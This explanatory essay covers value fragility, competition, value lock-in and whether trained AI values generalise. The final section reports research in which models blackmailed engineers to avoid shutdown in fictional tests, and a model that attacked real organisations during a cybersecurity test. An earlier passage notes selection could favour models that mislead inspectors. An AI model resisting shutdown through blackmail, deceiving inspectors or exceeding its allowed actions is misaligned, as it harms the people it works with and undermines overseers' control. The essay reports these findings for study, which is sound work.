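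Value drift and moral progress can look alike from outside, but they differ in cause. One test is whether people can give a reason for the change that their younger selves might have accepted. A woman who drops her objection to mixed marriage after getting to know a couple can give such a reason. There may be none if opinions shift because a recommendation system promotes whatever keeps people watching. The test is imperfect, since a stubborn younger self might reject a good reason and a clever persuader can find reasons for almost any change.

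### How much goes if one value is missing?

In *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay in Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless whatever shapes it has inherited human morals and "metamorals" in detail. Metamorals are roughly the standards people use to judge and improve their morals.

His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition would work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they reflect anything real, so it would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends when it had done neither. A third might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would enjoy them. All three minds have nearly every human value, but the futures they would create seem close to worthless.

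Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence might never get bored, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. For example, a visitor with thirty evenings in a town does well to try several restaurants and then return to the best one every night. Most people would be sick of it within a week or two, but a mind that didn't get bored would have no reason to go elsewhere.

Whether one omission ruins everything depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose people value four things, but an AI forgets one and divides 100 units of effort among the other three. If the total value is the four amounts multiplied together, it is zero. Now suppose instead that each part adds value equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. Four shares of 25 are worth 20 in total, and three shares of 33.3 are worth 17.3, so forgetting one part reduces the total by only 13%. Yudkowsky himself says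 that only some omissions would be fatal. Consciousness is the best candidate for a part that multiplies the rest, whereas a love of gardens looks more like one that adds to it.

Adding a wrong aim may also do less harm than leaving out a right one. *On the fragility of values* argues that an AI pursuing the full list of human values plus some other goal would still produce a good world, if satisfying the human values took few resources. On this view, the fragile stage is defining the values, which are fairly robust once spelled out in full. A commenter adds that a system can produce a great deal of something without aiming at it, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide. The commenter also thinks that omitting things people want only as a means to something else, which might include autonomy, would make no difference.

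A slightly wrong aim does little damage in ordinary situations. A route planner that minimises distance chooses much the same route as one that minimises time for most journeys, and their choices differ badly only when the shortest route is a mountain track. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for an AI that searches every possible arrangement of the world for the one that scores highest, and weaker for an AI that acts within limits or shares power with others.

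People's values also differ, yet few of us think a future shaped by strangers from another culture would be nearly worthless. This suggests that not every small difference is fatal. Perhaps people mostly agree on the values without which everything else would be worth little, and disagree on those whose loss would only subtract from the total. If so, an AI would need to share a few essential values with us but could differ in many others. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, but he doesn't expect one to appear unless something that wants such a galaxy works to create it.

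### Serving someone who can't understand you

Even a complete list of human values would be a list of human ideas, and a superintelligence would have options that those ideas fit badly. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, uses an analogy. He writes seven short memoirs by imaginary humans whose job is to do what ants want, as the ants themselves understand it. He assumes that the ants could somehow get humans to do this.

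| What the humans do | How it turns out |
|---|---|
| Carry out tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | Disease destroys colonies, because the humans never learned about disease |
| Maximise their own satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies |
| Study the world in their spare time but act only as before | They identify a deadly fungus and carry on building bridges |
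| Give the ants information and do nothing else | They can tell ants where food is but can't explain infection |
| Act on what they know, but only in ways that ants recognise | They lead infected ants away, but a fungicide is off limits and many colonies collapse |
| Change anything except ant hills and other things sacred to ants | They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect ants, which never leave Earth |
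| Work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council argues over rival theories and sends some ants off at nearly the speed of light |

Rules strict enough to prevent anteater farms would also prevent the fungicide. Bengio's Scientist AI, which would answer questions without acting, resembles the humans who only give information. Conitzer thinks such an AI might be far less helpful than it could have been, even if it worked as intended.

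The council faces the same problem as coherent extrapolated volition. An ant that could understand relativity would be so unlike an ant that there may be no fact about what ants would want if they understood it. If the council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them. An AI could face a similar problem with human values. Conitzer mentions people who care about what happens to ghosts, and it is unclear how an AI that knows there are no ghosts should treat that concern.

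The analogy with ants may exaggerate the gap between people and a superintelligence. Conitzer considers whether language and culture let people keep learning, so that with enough effort and help they could still usefully weigh in on an AI's decisions. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already near its limit, but sees no reason to be confident that people could understand everything important. People also know that there are things they don't understand, an advantage ants presumably lack. A patient who can't follow her surgeon's reasoning can ask for a second opinion or refuse the operation. That helps only if the surgeon describes the choice honestly, and if what matters most can be explained in terms she can follow.

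Conitzer suggests that people might feel safer trusting a superintelligence if there are objective moral facts for it to discover. But he asks whether we would accept it if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

### How competition changes values

Conitzer's humans keep trying to serve the ants, however badly it goes. Competition could replace helpers like these with others that care less.

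Bostrom described the danger in a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*. People spend a lot of time on music, jokes and conversation, and some of these habits may have evolved because they showed others that a person was healthy and clever. If digital minds could prove their abilities with a test that took little effort, those that gave up music would have more time to work and copy themselves. In his bleakest case, the winners aren't conscious, and an advanced civilisation carries on with nobody to enjoy it. He proposed a singleton that could control such competition.

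A small disadvantage in growth, if it lasts, is enough to leave the people who hold certain values with almost none of a civilisation's wealth. Suppose 99% of the wealth belongs to groups that spend part of it on art and leisure, and their wealth grows by 8% a year. The other 1% belongs to groups that reinvest nearly everything and grow by 10%. After about 250 years the groups that reinvest own half of all wealth, and after 500 years they own 99%, even though no group has changed its values.

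Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems too. Selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems vary, developers build new ones from old ones, and customers choose those that work best. If a model that misleads inspectors earns more money, companies will tend to make more like it. However, people do much of the choosing, at least for now. They can choose honest models wherever they can recognise dishonesty, so the pressure Hendrycks describes is most dangerous where they can't.

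Good agents might be able to protect themselves by copying whatever works for their rivals. Someone who wants to fill a galaxy with happy lives can gather resources just as a paper-clip maximiser would, and use them differently only at the end. Christiano called this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith gives reasons it might fail. Good agents may refuse to lie, have frail human bodies to protect, and use resources to ensure that their successors share their values.

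Carlsmith is most worried about what he calls locusts, beings that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They would burn up a galaxy if that let them reach the next one slightly sooner, and anyone who wanted to keep the galaxy for something else would fall behind. A treaty can help two ordinary rivals in an arms race because both would prefer to spend less on weapons, but it offers locusts nothing because they enjoy building weapons.

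That leaves preventing locusts from arising or becoming powerful, which could require frightening control over what everyone else may build. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need some control of this kind. He also allows that a locust world might be less bleak than it sounds, since beings that build spaceships have to be intelligent and might be conscious. A reply to Carlsmith offers a guess that ignoring locusts altogether would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%, but it calls for serious precautions if defenders don't have a big enough advantage in space.

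Hanson objects to treating this as a problem with AI in particular. He argues that the values of human descendants would drift too, and could in time seem as strange to us as an AI's. This is a fair point, because people would change even without AI. But human drift has been limited so far because every generation starts with much the same kind of brain, and babies are born with a need for affection and a dislike of pain, whatever their parents believe. An AI has no such starting point unless someone provides it, and people could lose theirs if they began redesigning their children.

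### Why values could become permanent

Selection can't favor some values over others if every copy of an AI is identical. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of values, and institutions that competently pursue them, for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Human institutions change partly because their founders die and the next generation sees things differently. An AI needn't die, and people or other AIs can copy it exactly and compare the copies to find damage.

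Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a dominant world power could use this to fix a constitution for good:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AI authority over the armed forces and police, which are themselves AIs and robots built to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AI in several places.
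4. It regularly reloads the original to check that later versions, which have kept learning, still have the same goals.

Later readers of a written constitution can interpret the same words differently. Reloading the original deals with this weakness. Forethought compares reloading to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle a dispute about what the US Constitution means.

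Values could last in other ways too. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator might not need secret police, because he could design citizens who approved of him. People might also edit their own minds. For example, a religious zealot could make himself unable to doubt. And if defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, whoever settles a system first might keep it for as long as they like.

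Every empire so far has fallen or changed beyond recognition, which seems to be evidence against the idea that values could be locked in. Forethought replies that a roulette ball also moves wildly before it settles in a slot. Death, new inventions and foreign rivals have kept societies changing, and AI might remove all three. But lock-in would also require preventing every future disturbance, and it isn't clear that anyone could. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

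Leaders could keep power permanently even if they could secure it for only a short time at first. Forethought describes leaders who secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Their success depends on whether the risk of losing power falls at each stage. If the risk stays at 10%, they have a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and will almost certainly lose power eventually. If it starts at 10% and halves at each stage, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks somebody might already be able to reach it.

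### The arithmetic of copying

The same reasoning applies when one generation of AI passes its values to the next. If each generation has a 1% risk of corrupting the values, as in the handover example, and the damage is never repaired, the values have a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. If developers replaced their models every six months, 1,000 generations would take 500 years.

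Comparing copies greatly reduces the risk of corruption. Suppose three copies each have a 1% chance of corruption per generation, and after every generation a program compares them and replaces any odd one out with the version the other two share. The values are in danger only if at least two copies fail in the same generation. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, and it falls further with more copies.

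| Number of copies | Survive 100 generations | Survive 1,000 generations | Survive a million generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 97% | 74% | Practically zero |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 9 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 99% |

Nine copies take few resources to keep, which is why Finnveden and his co-authors can talk about such long spans of time. But the table assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a fault in one copy doesn't make a fault in another more likely. Errors from cosmic rays, which flip single bits of computer memory, are close to independent, but the more worrying errors are not. One persuasive argument could convert every copy, because they all reason alike. A bug in the comparison program could replace good copies with bad ones. And if the original specification contained a mistake, the system would preserve that mistake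 in every copy.

If one error in ten is shared in this way, each generation has a 0.1% chance of corrupting all the copies at once. Three copies then have about a 29% chance of surviving 1,000 generations, instead of 74%, and adding more copies cannot raise the chance above 37%. If every error is shared, the chance falls back to 0.004%, however many copies there are.

Making the copies different from one another would reduce shared errors. Separate teams could build AIs with different designs and have them check one another, so an argument that fooled one might not fool the rest. But these AIs would probably understand the same values slightly differently, which would make it harder to tell an error from an honest disagreement.

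### Making a mistake permanent

A method that protects good values also protects bad ones. Forethought suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have shaped the very long-term future, if the country leads in AI and builds its liberal ideas into lasting institutions. But their Constitution also stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out amending that clause any earlier. Congress banned the imports from the first day it could. If the clause had had no end date and an incorruptible AI had enforced it, the ban might never have come.

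Moral progress may also need new people. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones have better ideas. Forethought suggests that morality may work similarly. If so, moral progress could end even without a dictator once people could choose the values of their children and of new AIs. In 1958, for example, parents who wanted decent children would mostly have chosen children who agreed with the 96%.

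Refusing to lock anything in is also dangerous, because future fascists might lock in their own values. One compromise would be to fix only a short list of rules, such as a ban on slavery and a right to change everything else. That would mostly protect the ability to revise. But an authority strong enough to enforce the rules would have to last as long as they did, and it would have to decide what counts as slavery when a worker is a copied program. Forethought also warns that a world committed only to minimal norms could gradually end up with much more thorough lock-in.

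How much harm freezing today's values would do depends on how good those values are. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the essay series that includes *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that the best possible future is a very narrow target, which people would have to pursue deliberately. If that is right, freezing today's values would almost certainly miss it. If many futures would be about equally good, a freeze would do less harm, and protecting values against drift would be more worthwhile.

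### Do trained values hold in new situations?

Exact copying is useful only if the original AI has the right values. Developers can't yet write values directly into an AI, so they train it on a limited set of situations and hope it behaves well in others.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to correct a failure that researchers at Anthropic had found a year earlier. In fictional dilemmas, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases. Training a model on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well improved its scores on the test but not on separate audits of its behaviour.

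Another kind of training carried over much better. The researchers trained older Claude models to give good advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour on the blackmail test and similar ones then fell to about zero, even though the AI itself never faced the dilemma in training. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

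Training an AI on examples with reasons seems to work better than training it on examples alone. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that blackmail fell from 22% to 3% when the example answers included ethical reasoning, and that the same answers without the reasoning helped much less. The advice training also did as well with about 3 million tokens as training on cases resembling the test did with 85 million. These results give some support to the idea that an AI can learn concerns that apply to cases it hasn't seen, as well as approved responses.

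In a shorter post of the same name, Anthropic writes that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But the test covers only one well-known kind of failure. Two months after the post, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real organisations during the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has also written that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The perfect blackmail scores are compatible with Lindsey's account, since some training methods may carry over to new settings much better than others. But unless developers know in advance which methods will carry over, they can't rely on a good result in one setting to predict the result in another.

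The likely origin of the blackmail shows how a model can acquire values that nobody chose. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic thinks the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. If so, the models picked up a character that people had invented as a warning. Later models will also learn from what people write about AI, including news stories about the blackmail.

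It is also unclear how long the effects of good training last. In separate work, Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to correct alignment failures, but it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Developers train their models extensively in this way to make them better at coding and research. The 1% risk per generation in the arithmetic above is invented, and testing whether such improvements survive would be a first step towards measuring it.
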